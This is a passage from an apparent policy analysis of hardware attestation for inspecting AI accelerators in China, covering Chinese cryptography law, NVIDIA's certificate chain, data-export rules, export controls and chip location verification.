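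A foreign inspector in China has more reason to worry about a secret weakness in SM2 than about one in P-256. A weakness in SM2 would help China, the party under inspection, forge reports from Chinese accelerators, whereas a weakness in P-256 would presumably help the United States, which has little reason to forge them. An inspector can therefore reasonably prefer ECDSA even without evidence that SM2 is weak. There is no public sign of such a weakness, and using one for forgery would put at risk an algorithm that protects China's own banks and government systems.

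A weakness in SM3 that allowed collisions would help an operator only if they could prepare two versions of the firmware with the same digest, have the harmless one approved and then run the other. The operator of a foreign accelerator could not do this, because they don't write the firmware and cannot sign it. The risk is more serious for a Chinese accelerator if its manufacturer cooperates with the operator. A weakness in SM4 would expose the session's contents but would not make a false report pass.

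Predictable random numbers, an extracted AK or a falsely issued certificate are more plausible ways to cheat than a trapdoor in the curve, and none of them depends on the choice between SM2 and ECDSA. An inspector with a limited budget would do better to examine the chip's random number generator than to search for a trapdoor.

### China's separate path on post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key d from the public key P, which would break both SM2 and ECDSA. NIST, the American standards agency, has selected three signature schemes meant to resist such an attack: ML-DSA, FN-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA and FN-DSA depend on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions.

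China has not adopted these schemes and is choosing its own. It held a national algorithm competition in 2018 (Wang, *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*) and began the present search in 2025. Designers could update their submissions until the end of June 2026. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards plans several rounds of evaluation and has not fixed the number of winners. It reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, so a manufacturer that built a leading candidate into silicon early could end up with a version that differs from the standard.

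*NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in three days in September, at the start of public review. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. Coding errors are usually easy to repair, but a broken design may have to be withdrawn. Open review is meant to find such breaks early, and they do not reflect badly on the candidates that survive.

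Part of the reason for a separate path is technical. Wang Xiaoyun has argued that algebraic structure makes lattice schemes somewhat less secure and that lattices without it largely avoid the problem. The evidence so far does not show that the American schemes are unsafe in practice. Kang Yin's 2026 *Securities Times* article, *“抗量子密码”成色几何？多家A股公司回应*, cites a brokerage's account of four recent papers on lattice cryptography from the AI company Anthropic, only one of which proposes a theoretical quantum attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded on 1 December 2026 that, at the sizes used in ML-DSA, the attack would need far more resources than is practical.

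Chinese post-quantum standards are still some way off. In March 2026, Quantum Zeitgeist's *China Forecasts National Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* reported a forecast that national standards would arrive within that period. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a list from the national cybersecurity standards committee, includes no post-quantum algorithm among the standards issued since 2023. In early December 2026, two listed security companies, 纬德信息 and 山石网科, told investors that the domestic algorithm standards were still unpublished, according to Kang. Datang Telecom, another listed company, said that its post-quantum chip was in preliminary research.

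The chip company Hygon (海光信息) and two partners have already put a post-quantum migration system into production on a securities firm's online trading platform. In August 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium of state companies led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project to develop post-quantum algorithms for telecoms, energy and finance, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026). Such projects could influence the standards, but using their code now would not satisfy the algorithm note in the certification catalogue.

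Some parts of an attestation scheme need quantum-resistant algorithms more urgently than others. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted session today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. A report signature is safer, because the inspector checks it within seconds against a fresh nonce, and forging an old report years later would achieve little. The firmware-signing key is the most exposed in the long run, because its algorithm is fixed in the boot code and an accelerator might still be running when quantum computers arrive.

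For that boot code, a manufacturer designing a chip in late 2026 can choose ML-DSA, which has no Chinese standard, or SM2, which a quantum computer would be able to break. ML-DSA might be allowed in CII through the SCA's review and appraisal. Under Shanghai's guide, operators go to the SCA where no standard exists, and China has none for post-quantum signatures. The SCA could answer that SM2 already covers signatures, or that the applicant should wait for China to select its own post-quantum algorithms.

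## Vendor-held keys, certificate issuers and verification servers abroad

An accelerator that signs its reports with SM2 can still depend on an American company to certify the chip's key, sign its firmware and publish the reference values. NVIDIA does all three for its own chips and has published enough about them for outsiders to trace each key. Chinese law does not ban manufacturer-held keys as such, and the licensing rules for certificate issuers probably do not apply to chips. The rules on sending data abroad and the possibility that NVIDIA withdraws its services are more serious obstacles.

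### NVIDIA's keys, from the factory to the inspector

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into the fuses of each GPU. NVIDIA describes this key as "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system", but that description applies to the finished chip. If factory equipment generated the key before writing it into the fuses, someone could have kept a copy and could use it to sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

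Gu, Stephen and colleagues used NVIDIA's scattered public material and experiments on its driver to work out how the H100, a Hopper GPU, uses this key (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). As the GPU starts, it derives its AK from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the AK inside the chip, so when an update to the measured firmware changes the AK, the operator does not have to ask NVIDIA for a new certificate.

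The verifier checks a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The AK | The chip's device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | One GPU | NVIDIA's provisioning issuer | GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioning issuer | NVIDIA | Driver |
| Model | The issuer for a GPU model | NVIDIA's root | Driver |
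| Root | Itself | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.

NVIDIA is more specific about where it keeps the upper keys for the switch tray, which connects the GPUs in a GB200 server rack. For the key that signs the tray's TPM reports, NVIDIA lists a root key in an internal service, an intermediate key at its headquarters and a separate issuing key for each factory. It probably arranges the GPU keys similarly. The TPM's manufacturer certifies the TPM's EK, so an inspector who checks the whole rack relies on at least two companies. Separate security chips guard the tray's firmware, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from other issuers for them, so an operator cannot simply switch to a Chinese issuer.

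NVIDIA also holds the firmware-signing key, as Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). Three online services complete the scheme, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes:

- The **reference value service** supplies signed files with the measurements that genuine firmware should produce.
- The **certificate status service** reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.
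- The **remote attestation service** does the whole check in NVIDIA's cloud and returns a signed result.

An inspector who uses the first two can do the check on their own computer. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the matching reference files and compares up to 64 measurements with the permitted values.

Outside systems that hold state secrets, the Chinese rules apply to these keys and services as follows:

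| Key or service | Where it is | Main Chinese rule at issue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key and AK | In the chip, in China | SCA approval of key management in critical infrastructure | Doubtful in critical infrastructure, allowed elsewhere |
| Issuing and root keys | NVIDIA's headquarters and factories | Licensing of electronic certification | Probably outside the rule |
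| Firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | The same SCA approval rule, on its strict reading | Allowed outside critical infrastructure |
| Key that signs reference values | NVIDIA | None aimed at it | Allowed |
| Status and verification servers | NVIDIA's cloud | Data export | Depends on what the operator sends |

### Who may be the "trusted party"

Chinese standards give the manufacturer a similar role. Under GM/T 0011, the SCA's attestation standard, the manufacturer generates the EK, and a "trusted party" signs the EK's certificate before anyone uses the platform. The module must generate the AK internally, and a certificate issuer may ask for evidence of this before certifying the AK. The provisions on platform identity don't require the trusted party to be Chinese, to hold a licence or to be independent of the manufacturer.

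The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to sign the key's certificate because it controls the factory where the key enters the chip. A Chinese certificate company could sign instead, but it would have to station staff at the factory or accept the manufacturer's list of keys. If it worked from a list, its signature would add little assurance, and the inspector would have one more company to trust.

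### Does a device certificate need a licence?

A company that provides electronic certification services in China needs two permissions. Article 22 of the State Council's 2023 regulations requires the SCA's permission to use cryptography in these services, and the Electronic Signature Law makes that permission a condition for the general licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Article 23 requires the company to follow the SCA's technical rules. A company that breaks them can lose its permission and, if it earned 300,000 yuan or more from the violation, pay a fine of up to three times that income.

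The SCA's new measures for this regime took effect on 1 July 2026, replacing those of 2009, according to USITO's *SCA Released Administrative Measures for the Use of Cryptography in Electronic Certification*. Under the SCA's licence guide, the applicant must be a company with legal personality, and its certification system must be in China and meet Chinese cryptography standards. The ministry's draft measures on electronic certification would also require at least 60 specialised staff and registered capital of 70 million yuan (about 9.7 million dollars).

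NVIDIA's scheme could not meet these conditions because the company keeps its upper keys outside China and every component it lists for the switch tray signs with 384-bit ECDSA. If China treated device certificates as an electronic certification service, NVIDIA would be providing that service without a licence.

The Electronic Signature Law probably does not cover GPU attestation. Article 2 defines an electronic signature as data that identifies the signatory and shows that the signatory approves the content. A GPU that signs a firmware digest identifies itself, but it doesn't approve anything, and no person is signing through it. The ministry's draft expressly excludes activities that only identify a certificate's holder. It also describes a provider as a body that certifies signatures needing third-party certification, whereas NVIDIA vouches for its own products.

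Current practice is also designed for people and organisations. In November 2026 China.com published a promotional article for the certificate company 天威诚信, describing an association standard for issuers that the company helped draft. The standard has four types of electronic signature certificate, a high and a basic grade each for individuals and organisations, and none for devices. Issuers must check each applicant's identity themselves and sign a service agreement directly with the applicant, but a chip cannot sign an agreement. The company's own procedure also records the applicant's consent. If the standard did apply to chips, a Chinese issuer could not leave the identity check to NVIDIA's factory.

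The design of the H100 also supports the conclusion that not every device certificate needs a licence. Each GPU signs the certificate for its own attestation key, so if every such certificate needed one, every H100 in a Chinese data centre would be an unlicensed issuer. Many phones would be too, because they also certify keys they generate.

One reason for doubt is that the State Council's regulations use the term "electronic certification service" without defining it, and the SCA may read it broadly in its own rules. Another is that the exclusion in the ministry's draft could imply that certificates used only for identification are covered today, since otherwise the drafters would not have needed to exclude them. The exclusion more likely clarifies the existing position, because the Electronic Signature Law's definition already covers only signatures that show approval.

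NVIDIA could also argue that the new measures do not cover its chip certification because it takes place outside China. The SCA's March 2025 draft limited the measures to services within China, and the factories where NVIDIA certifies its chips are probably abroad. The argument is weaker for the online status service if operators in China use it.

The legal position could change if an agreement on AI treated each report as the operator's formal declaration of compliance. The operator would then be approving content, and the chip's certificate would start to resemble one for an electronic signature. The operator would be safer signing a separate declaration with a certificate from a licensed Chinese company and submitting the chip's report as technical evidence.

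Certification for government use needs separate approval under Article 24 of the 2023 regulations. The SCA's 2024 measures on e-government certification define this service as certifying electronic signatures for government activities. The provider needs at least 30 specialised staff and a system in China that meets Chinese standards. It must also join a unified trust system, and a foreign-invested provider may face a national security review. When a GPU in a city government's computing centre reports its firmware, that is not a government activity, so its factory certificate is probably outside these measures too. But a ministry that signed an official confirmation of the inspection results would need a certificate from an approved provider.

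### Foreign certificates and the national source of trust

Under Article 26 of the Electronic Signature Law, the ministry can approve certificates that a foreign provider issued abroad, on the basis of an agreement or reciprocity. Approved certificates have the same legal effect as Chinese ones. An agreement on AI could be written to serve as the basis for this approval.

Recognition under Article 26 would be of limited help, because an inspector in Geneva can verify a signature without any legal recognition in China. It would matter mainly if an operator disputed a failed inspection before a Chinese court or regulator. Article 26 also applies to certificates for electronic signatures, so the argument that NVIDIA needs no licence makes it doubtful that the ministry could recognise device certificates under this article. Negotiators who want the reports to have legal force in China should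 provide for that directly in the agreement.

Article 29 of the 2023 regulations calls for a unified national trust mechanism and makes the SCA responsible for planning and managing the "source of trust" (信任源) for electronic certification, in effect the roots above Chinese certificate issuers. The SCA must also promote mutual recognition between services. The article places no duty on chip manufacturers or data centres, and the regulations contain no penalty for relying on another root, so NVIDIA's root is compatible with Article 29 as it stands. The SCA might later cite the article in a rule requiring device certificates in some facilities to chain to a national root, though NVIDIA could again reply that device certificates are not electronic certification.

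### Two certificates and the key management centre

Chinese certificate systems normally give each user two key pairs, with a certificate for each. The user's device generates the signing pair and keeps its private key. A key management centre generates the encryption pair, sends the private key to the user in encrypted form and stores a copy. The centre can use this copy to recover data if the user loses the key or the authorities make a lawful request. An earlier SCA licence guide required issuers to meet the technical standard for certificate systems to obtain permission, so this arrangement is part of how Chinese issuers work.

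A signing key does not need a backup copy, because if the user loses the key, the issuer can certify a new one and anyone can still verify the old signatures. A copy would only let someone else sign in the user's name. A key management centre that held a copy of an accelerator's attestation key (AK) could therefore forge the accelerator's reports.

Under GM/T 0011, key management centres also do not hold attestation keys, because the module generates the AK itself and must not release the EK. The EK is usually a decryption key, so a rule requiring key management centres to generate all decryption keys would conflict with this SCA standard. Storing a copy would make more sense for the separate platform encryption key that the standard mentions.

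The two-certificate system could still expose the session between the facility and the inspector. A certified Chinese gateway may use an encryption key pair from a key management centre. In one common mode, one side encrypts the session secret with the other side's public key, so a centre with a copy of the private key could decrypt a recorded session. That would reveal the reports to the Chinese authorities, who could get them from the operator anyway, but it would not let them alter a report, because the AK's signature is inside the session. An inspector who needs to send confidential material into the facility should encrypt it separately.

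### Attestation reports as data leaving China

A single report reveals little beyond one chip's identity and firmware version. Daily reports from 20,000 accelerators would reveal the size of the facility, the models it uses, how quickly it is expanding and which chips run firmware with known flaws.

Chinese law restricts the export of "important data" (重要数据). Under the State Council's network data regulations, in force since January 2025, this means data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The amount and precision of the data can matter as well as the subject. A complete set of reports from a large AI centre could plausibly meet this definition, especially if the centre is critical infrastructure.

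Under the Cyberspace Administration's 2024 rules on cross-border data, a company need not treat data as important for export purposes unless the authorities have notified it or published a classification that covers the data. If they have, the company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration before exporting the data. One assessment can cover a continuing flow of reports for three years. Since 20 August 2026, processors of important data have also had to carry out a risk assessment every year. Checking the reports on a screen in Geneva would not avoid these rules, because the Cyberspace Administration also treats remote access from abroad as export.

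Article 36 of the Data Security Law may be a greater obstacle because it applies to data of any importance. Without approval from the competent Chinese authorities, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. The fine is up to one million yuan, or up to five million if the consequences are serious. An American export control officer would very likely count as law enforcement. An inspector from an international organisation might not, and a technical body with no power to impose penalties would have the best argument that it falls outside the article. The article also allows the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties, so an agreement could name the approving authority and give standing approval for a fixed list of data.

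Ordinary use of NVIDIA's services also sends data abroad. Under the privacy notice for its remote attestation service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and certificates. Checking the report locally sends less data, but NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that a request to the status service still identifies the certificate being checked. A Chinese operator that checks its GPUs this way tells an American company which chips are behind which network address. The operator could avoid this by sending the reports only to the inspector, who would then contact NVIDIA from abroad.

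### If NVIDIA's servers are unreachable

The accelerator does not need NVIDIA's servers to start or to sign a report. The verifier does need some of them:

| Step | Without NVIDIA's servers |
|---|---|
| GPU checks its firmware signature | Works |
| GPU signs a report | Works |
| Verifier checks the certificate signatures | Works with a stored root certificate |
| Verifier checks for revoked certificates | Fails, or relies on an old answer |
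| Verifier compares the measurements | Works for firmware versions whose reference files it has saved |
| NVIDIA checks the report in its cloud | Fails |

An inspector can query NVIDIA's servers from another country, so a blocked connection between China and NVIDIA would not in itself stop an inspection. It would affect an operator that uses attestation for its own purposes. The GPU's confidential mode protects customers' data from the operator, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run in this mode only after attestation succeeds. On an isolated network, a local check can stall when its status request times out. The GPU can still run ordinary work outside confidential mode.

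NVIDIA's *Integration Options* advertises the company's local option as having "zero network dependencies after setup" but rates its network dependency as medium. The medium rating is more accurate. Intel's own attestation service can run a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, and Intel notes that this verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data inside the customer's network. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for isolated systems and for customers with strict rules on where data may go. Trust Outpost would suit a Chinese data centre technically, but it requires an agreement with NVIDIA, which American law might prevent. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* warns that all production deployments will eventually need an access key from NVIDIA. The company could then refuse service to a particular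 customer without shutting down a server.

A stored status answer can be out of date, since a revocation can happen an hour after the verifier saved it, and an operator who supplies the saved answers has a motive to keep using a favourable one. Inspectors should therefore fetch the status themselves or set a maximum age for stored answers, perhaps seven days. The agreement also needs to specify what happens if NVIDIA's servers are offline for longer than that. If the inspector must reject every report, a technical fault at NVIDIA would look like a Chinese violation, but accepting reports indefinitely would leave a stolen key usable for months.

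### If NVIDIA revokes certificates under sanctions

If the United States ordered NVIDIA to stop supporting a Chinese operator's accelerators, NVIDIA could revoke their certificates. The chips would continue to run, because a GPU does not check the status of its own certificates, but every inspection would fail. No chip manufacturer is known to have done this because of sanctions. But in 2022 Western issuers of web certificates revoked those of sanctioned Russian banks, and Russia set up its own national issuer.

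Revoking a device identity certificate affects one chip, while revoking a model certificate affects every GPU under it, including those of American customers. Sanctions against particular Chinese operators would therefore require NVIDIA to know which chips those operators had and revoke each chip's certificate. Sales records might not show this if an operator bought through resellers. NVIDIA could instead identify the chips using IP addresses and device identities from its attestation service, which gives operators another reason not to use the service.

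NVIDIA's verification results include a certificate's status and the reason for any revocation, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. Under the general internet standard for certificates, possible reasons include a compromised key and a withdrawn privilege. An agreement could require inspectors to reject a report if the certificate was revoked because of a compromised key, but to disregard a revocation for a withdrawn privilege. However, NVIDIA chooses the reason, and the standard also lets an issuer leave it unspecified.

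Withholding updates could have the same result more slowly. NVIDIA also revokes the certificates behind reference files, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to another driver or firmware version when this happens. If sanctions cut Chinese operators off from new versions, they would have to stay on old ones. If NVIDIA then revoked the certificate for an old version because of a real security flaw, thousands of Chinese accelerators would fail inspection although their operators had changed nothing.

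China would have good reason to reject an agreement under which an order from Washington could make its data centres appear non-compliant. The parties could record the status of every certificate when the inspections begin and accept a later revocation only if NVIDIA gives evidence that someone has stolen a key or that the firmware is unsafe. They would also need the right to keep using saved reference files. These terms would protect operators against politically motivated revocation, but an inspector might have to keep trusting a compromised chip while the parties argued over the evidence.

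## Import licences, security review and the use of foreign chips in practice

Under the Cryptography Law, Chinese authorities have two powers that could restrict purchases of AI accelerators containing NVIDIA's keys: import licensing and, for critical information infrastructure (CII), national security review. The licensing requirement very probably does not apply to accelerators. The limits they have placed on foreign AI chips since 2025 seem to be based mostly on other laws or on unpublished instructions.

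### The import licence

Article 28 of the Cryptography Law requires an import licence for commercial cryptography that has an encryption function and concerns national security or the public interest. Cryptography in mass consumer products is exempt. The commerce ministry, the SCA and the customs administration draw up a list of products that meet these conditions, so in practice an importer checks whether a product is on the list.

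The list that the SCA and the other two authorities issued in November 2020 has four items:

| Item | Function | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted telephones | Encrypting the data they transmit | None |
| Encrypted fax machines | Encrypting the data they transmit | None |
| Cryptographic machines and cards | Cryptographic computation as the main function | 10 gigabits a second of symmetric encryption |
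| VPN hardware | IPsec or SSL VPN as the main function | 10 gigabits a second of encrypted traffic |

The list also sets minimum key lengths, such as 64 bits for a symmetric cipher and 128 bits for an elliptic-curve algorithm. AES, ECDSA and the SM algorithms all exceed these minimums, so whether the list covers a product depends only on its function and speed.

An accelerator with built-in attestation seems to fall outside all four items on the list. It is not a phone, a fax machine or a VPN device, and its main function is multiplying matrices. The old core-function argument no longer limits the legal definition of cryptography, but it still applies here because the authorities wrote a main-function test into the list. In its confidential mode, an H100 exchanges encrypted data with the server's processor at roughly 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) a second, which is well above the speed threshold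 for a cryptographic machine, but a cryptographic machine must also meet the main-function test. A TPM imported on its own also seems to fall outside the list because, although its main function is cryptographic, it encrypts far too slowly.

The exemption for mass consumer products would be a weaker argument for an accelerator. *Commercial Cryptography Export Compliance*, by Wu, Ma and colleagues, cites the SCA's explanation that the term means products the public can buy through ordinary retail channels for personal use, with cryptography that users cannot easily change. A gaming graphics card probably qualifies, but a data-centre accelerator probably does not, because manufacturers sell it to companies under contract.

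Inspectors who do not trust the accelerator's own keys may want to put a separate card in each server to take and sign measurements. Cryptography may well be that card's main function, in which case its symmetric encryption speed would determine whether it needs an import licence. A card that only signs has no such speed and seems to need no licence. A card that also encrypts its reports needs very little speed. If 20,000 accelerators each produce one 10-kilobyte report a day, the daily total is 200 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could carry in 0.16 seconds.

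However, the threshold appears to apply to what the card can do, regardless of how the inspectors use it. A card with a standard encryption circuit could easily exceed 10 gigabits a second and would then need a licence. A card that encrypted all the traffic between accelerators would also need one. If a card only sends reports, its designers could avoid the licence requirement by choosing a slower circuit.

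English summaries of the list can mislead on this point. KPMG's *New Year Brings New Chinese Trade Controls on Cryptography* (2021) applies a threshold of 50,000 signatures a second to both imports and exports, but the official import list has no such threshold. A card that signs 60,000 reports a second could therefore need a licence for export from China even if it was imported without one.

The list has been stable since 2020. The 2025 licensing catalogue, which names the SCA among the authorities behind its rules, has the same four items and thresholds. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) compares the 2025 and 2026 editions line by line. The 2026 edition has about 84 more controlled items, but the comparison lists no change to the cryptography items. According to ChemRadar's *Updated China Catalogue of Dual-Use Items and Technologies*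 (2026), the catalogue still covers items controlled under the Cryptography Law, and importers need a licence even if it gives no customs code for their product. Declaring an inspection card under another code would not avoid the requirement.

An importer applies to the commerce ministry through its provincial office. The application includes a technical description of the cryptography and a statement of the end user and purpose, and the ministry reviews it with the SCA, as Inside Privacy explains. For an inspection card, the end user could be either the Chinese data centre that houses the card or the foreign body that reads its reports. An agreement should specify which, because the choice could affect the licensing decision.

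### Taking verification hardware out of China

China's export controls are wider than its import controls. Article 28 requires import licences only for cryptography that encrypts, but it lets the authorities control exports of any cryptography that concerns national security, the public interest or China's international obligations, including chips that only sign.

Since 1 December 2024, the cryptography entries have been part of a single control list for dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). ChemRadar's *China Unveils List of Dual-Use Items Subject to Export Control* (2024) reports the commerce ministry's statement that the merger did not change what China controls. Only the export part of the 2020 announcement lapsed.

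The new list, which the SCA issued jointly with three other authorities, has several entries that could cover verification hardware:

| Entry | Threshold | Possible example in an inspection scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Security chips | 10 gigabits a second of encryption, 50,000 signatures a second, or algorithms reserved for fields such as power, tax, policing and finance | A jointly designed attestation chip |
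| Cryptographic machines and cards | Cryptography as the main function, and either of the same two speeds | An inspection card |
| VPN hardware | 10 gigabits a second | A Chinese gateway for the inspectors' office |
| Key management products | Capacity for 10,000 managed objects | A server that generates or stores keys for a large AI centre |
| Cryptanalysis equipment | None | Tools for extracting keys from chips |
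| Development and test equipment | Specially designed for the entries above | A laboratory's test bench for attestation chips |

An ordinary TPM or Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) can probably be exported from China without a licence, because it signs far fewer reports than the threshold of 50,000 a second. The threshold for key management is easier to reach. If the partners wanted to install a copy of a Chinese key-management server in Geneva, they would need a licence for one built to manage the keys of 20,000 accelerators, but not for one limited to 8,000.

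It is less clear whether the controls cover accelerators themselves. The entry for security chips covers integrated circuits that wholly or partly perform cryptographic functions and, unlike the entry for cards, has no main-function test. Read literally, it includes any accelerator that encrypts at more than 10 gigabits a second. The name "security chip" suggests a narrower meaning, since people don't normally use it for AI accelerators. An exporter would still be wise to ask the commerce ministry before shipping one.

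This could affect inspectors who want to send a suspect accelerator to a laboratory abroad. They would also have to consider an entry on fast computers, which has nothing to do with cryptography. It covers machines above 8 "weighted teraflops", a measure of speed in 64-bit arithmetic. For most processors, the exporter adds up the trillions of 64-bit operations per second and multiplies the total by 0.3. Each H100 in a typical server performs about 34 trillion, so a server with eight of them scores

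8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82

and needs a licence. The H20, the weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for China, manages only about 1 trillion. A server with eight H20s scores 2.4 and falls well below the threshold, although it is very capable at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

The export list's entry for cryptanalysis equipment could apply to the inspectors' own tools, because it covers equipment for breaking, weakening or bypassing cryptography and sets no minimum performance. The import list has no such entry, so a team could bring in a device for extracting keys from chips without an import licence and then need an export licence to take it home. An agreement could solve this with a standing licence for a fixed list of equipment.

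When China and other states design hardware together, export controls can apply well before anything crosses a border. Wu and colleagues note that the Export Control Law also covers a Chinese citizen or organisation that provides a controlled item to a foreigner. A Chinese engineer might therefore need a licence to share a controlled design with a foreign colleague at a meeting in Beijing. If the proceeds of an unlicensed export exceed 500,000 yuan, the fine is five to ten times those proceeds. If the proceeds are lower, or there are none, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan.

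An attestation chip slow enough to be exported freely from China might still involve restricted know-how. In August 2020 the Chinese authorities added the design of cryptographic chips, including their security design, to a separate catalogue of export-restricted technologies, which has no speed thresholds. Wu and colleagues explain that, under the catalogue's licensing procedure, a Chinese company must obtain a letter of intent from the commerce ministry before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign partner. A joint design team that started work without this letter could already be in breach.

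Using published designs would partly solve the problem, because in the dual-use list the SCA and the other authorities exempt technology that is already in the public domain. Partners would have less to license if they started from an existing open-source security processor rather than a Chinese company's confidential design. The exemption does not clearly allow a company to publish a controlled design for the first time, so the Chinese partner should ask about that too.

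### National security review

Under Article 27 of the Cryptography Law, the cyberspace authorities, the SCA and other departments review certain purchases by CII operators. The SCA's 2025 rules on CII require a review when an operator buys network products or services "involving" (涉及) commercial cryptography and the purchase affects or may affect national security. This wording is broader than that of the rules on certified cryptography products. An accelerator that signs attestation reports involves cryptography even if it is not considered a cryptography product, so an operator cannot rely on the narrow reading of the approval rule to avoid a review.

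The Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force in their present form since February 2022, set out the procedure. The operator first judges whether the purchase could affect national security and applies for a review if it could. The authorities can also start a review themselves. An initial review normally takes 30 working days, and the authorities can extend it by 15. If the agencies involved disagree, a special review follows, which normally takes another 90 working days.

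Several review criteria could count against a foreign accelerator with vendor-held keys. The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the facility, and whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. The operator must also ask the supplier to promise not to stop supply or necessary technical support without a legitimate reason. NVIDIA could make that promise, but the parties might disagree about whether an American sanctions order was a legitimate reason to revoke certificates or withhold firmware updates.

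An operator that uses a product without the required review, or after the product has failed it, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The responsible individuals are each fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The authorities can fine the operator without first giving it a chance to correct the problem. If a facility has 1,000 servers that cost 2 million yuan each, the operator's fine would be 2 billion to 20 billion yuan, whereas the maximum fine for using unappraised algorithms there is 1 million yuan. The security review is therefore by far the greater financial risk for a large AI centre.

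In the best-known case, the Cyberspace Administration announced in May 2023 that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them.

### Trusted modules and attestation already on sale

Server makers have adapted to the Chinese rules by making the security chip a separate part. Lenovo does not support the integrated TPM for customers in mainland China, according to its server manual page *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*. These customers can instead install an adapter card with either a TCM or a TPM. Dell lists a separate TPM 2.0 from the Chinese company Nationz for its servers in China.

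Lenovo gives no legal reason for the arrangement, which may date from the old ban on foreign encryption products or may let each customer choose the module that its assessors prefer. In either case, Lenovo evidently does not regard the TPM standard as forbidden in China. The arrangement is weaker evidence about foreign keys, because a TPM adapter can contain a Chinese chip. An inspector who knows only that a server has a "TPM 2.0" should therefore check which company signed the certificate for its endorsement key (EK).

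A removable module also creates a technical problem, because a TPM stores the measurements that a server sends it but cannot identify the server. An operator could move the module to another machine that runs the approved firmware and have it sign a genuine report there. To detect this, the inspector needs a certificate that ties the module to one server, together with seals or visits to confirm that nobody has moved it. Attestation built into the accelerator avoids this particular problem.

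Chinese clouds have also offered attestation on foreign processors. Alibaba Cloud has rented out virtual machines that use Intel's SGX and TDX, two features that isolate a customer's program or virtual machine from the cloud operator and sign a report of what is running. Intel's root key is at the top of the certificate chain. Alibaba Cloud keeps copies of Intel's certificates on servers in its Chinese regions, so customers there don't have to contact Intel for every check. It also runs its own verification service.

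This is good evidence that foreign attestation is workable in ordinary commercial facilities in China, since a large company would be unlikely to advertise it if its lawyers thought that every use of a foreign attestation key was unlawful. It is much weaker evidence about critical information infrastructure (CII), because a cloud company can offer a function to general customers without using it to protect a designated system, and the authorities may never have examined the function under the approval rule.

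Alibaba Cloud's customers want protection from the cloud operator, but those who use its verification service rely on the same company to report the result. That arrangement would not suit an inspector either. Customers can avoid the problem by checking Intel's signatures themselves, and a foreign inspector should do the same.

### What enforcement can show

Early enforcement gave companies little indication of how strictly the authorities read these rules. In February 2021, a few weeks after the new import and export lists took effect, Wu and colleagues wrote that there were few cases to refer to and that the authorities' attitude to enforcement was ambiguous. They advised exporters to watch how the authorities handled applications for security chips and cryptographic machines.

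A small number of published penalties would not prove that the authorities tolerate foreign cryptography. An operator that obeys the first order to correct a breach may never pay a fine, and the secrecy around CII gives the authorities a reason not to publicise CII violations. Under Article 38, the commerce ministry and customs punish unlicensed imports and exports, and their decisions may cite trade or customs law instead of the Cryptography Law.

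### The H20 questioning and later limits on foreign chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to access or control it, and to submit supporting documents. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and reported statements by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

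The agency cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its legal basis. It did not cite the Cryptography Law, and it did not accuse NVIDIA of using the wrong algorithms or lacking a certificate. An H20 that signed its reports with SM2 would have raised the same concerns, because an American company would still have controlled its firmware.

The American proposals use much the same technology as attestation. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its device key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip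 at a distance d of at most

d ≤ c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. The time the chip takes to sign and the detours in real cables make the estimate less precise, but they can only make the chip look further away than it is.

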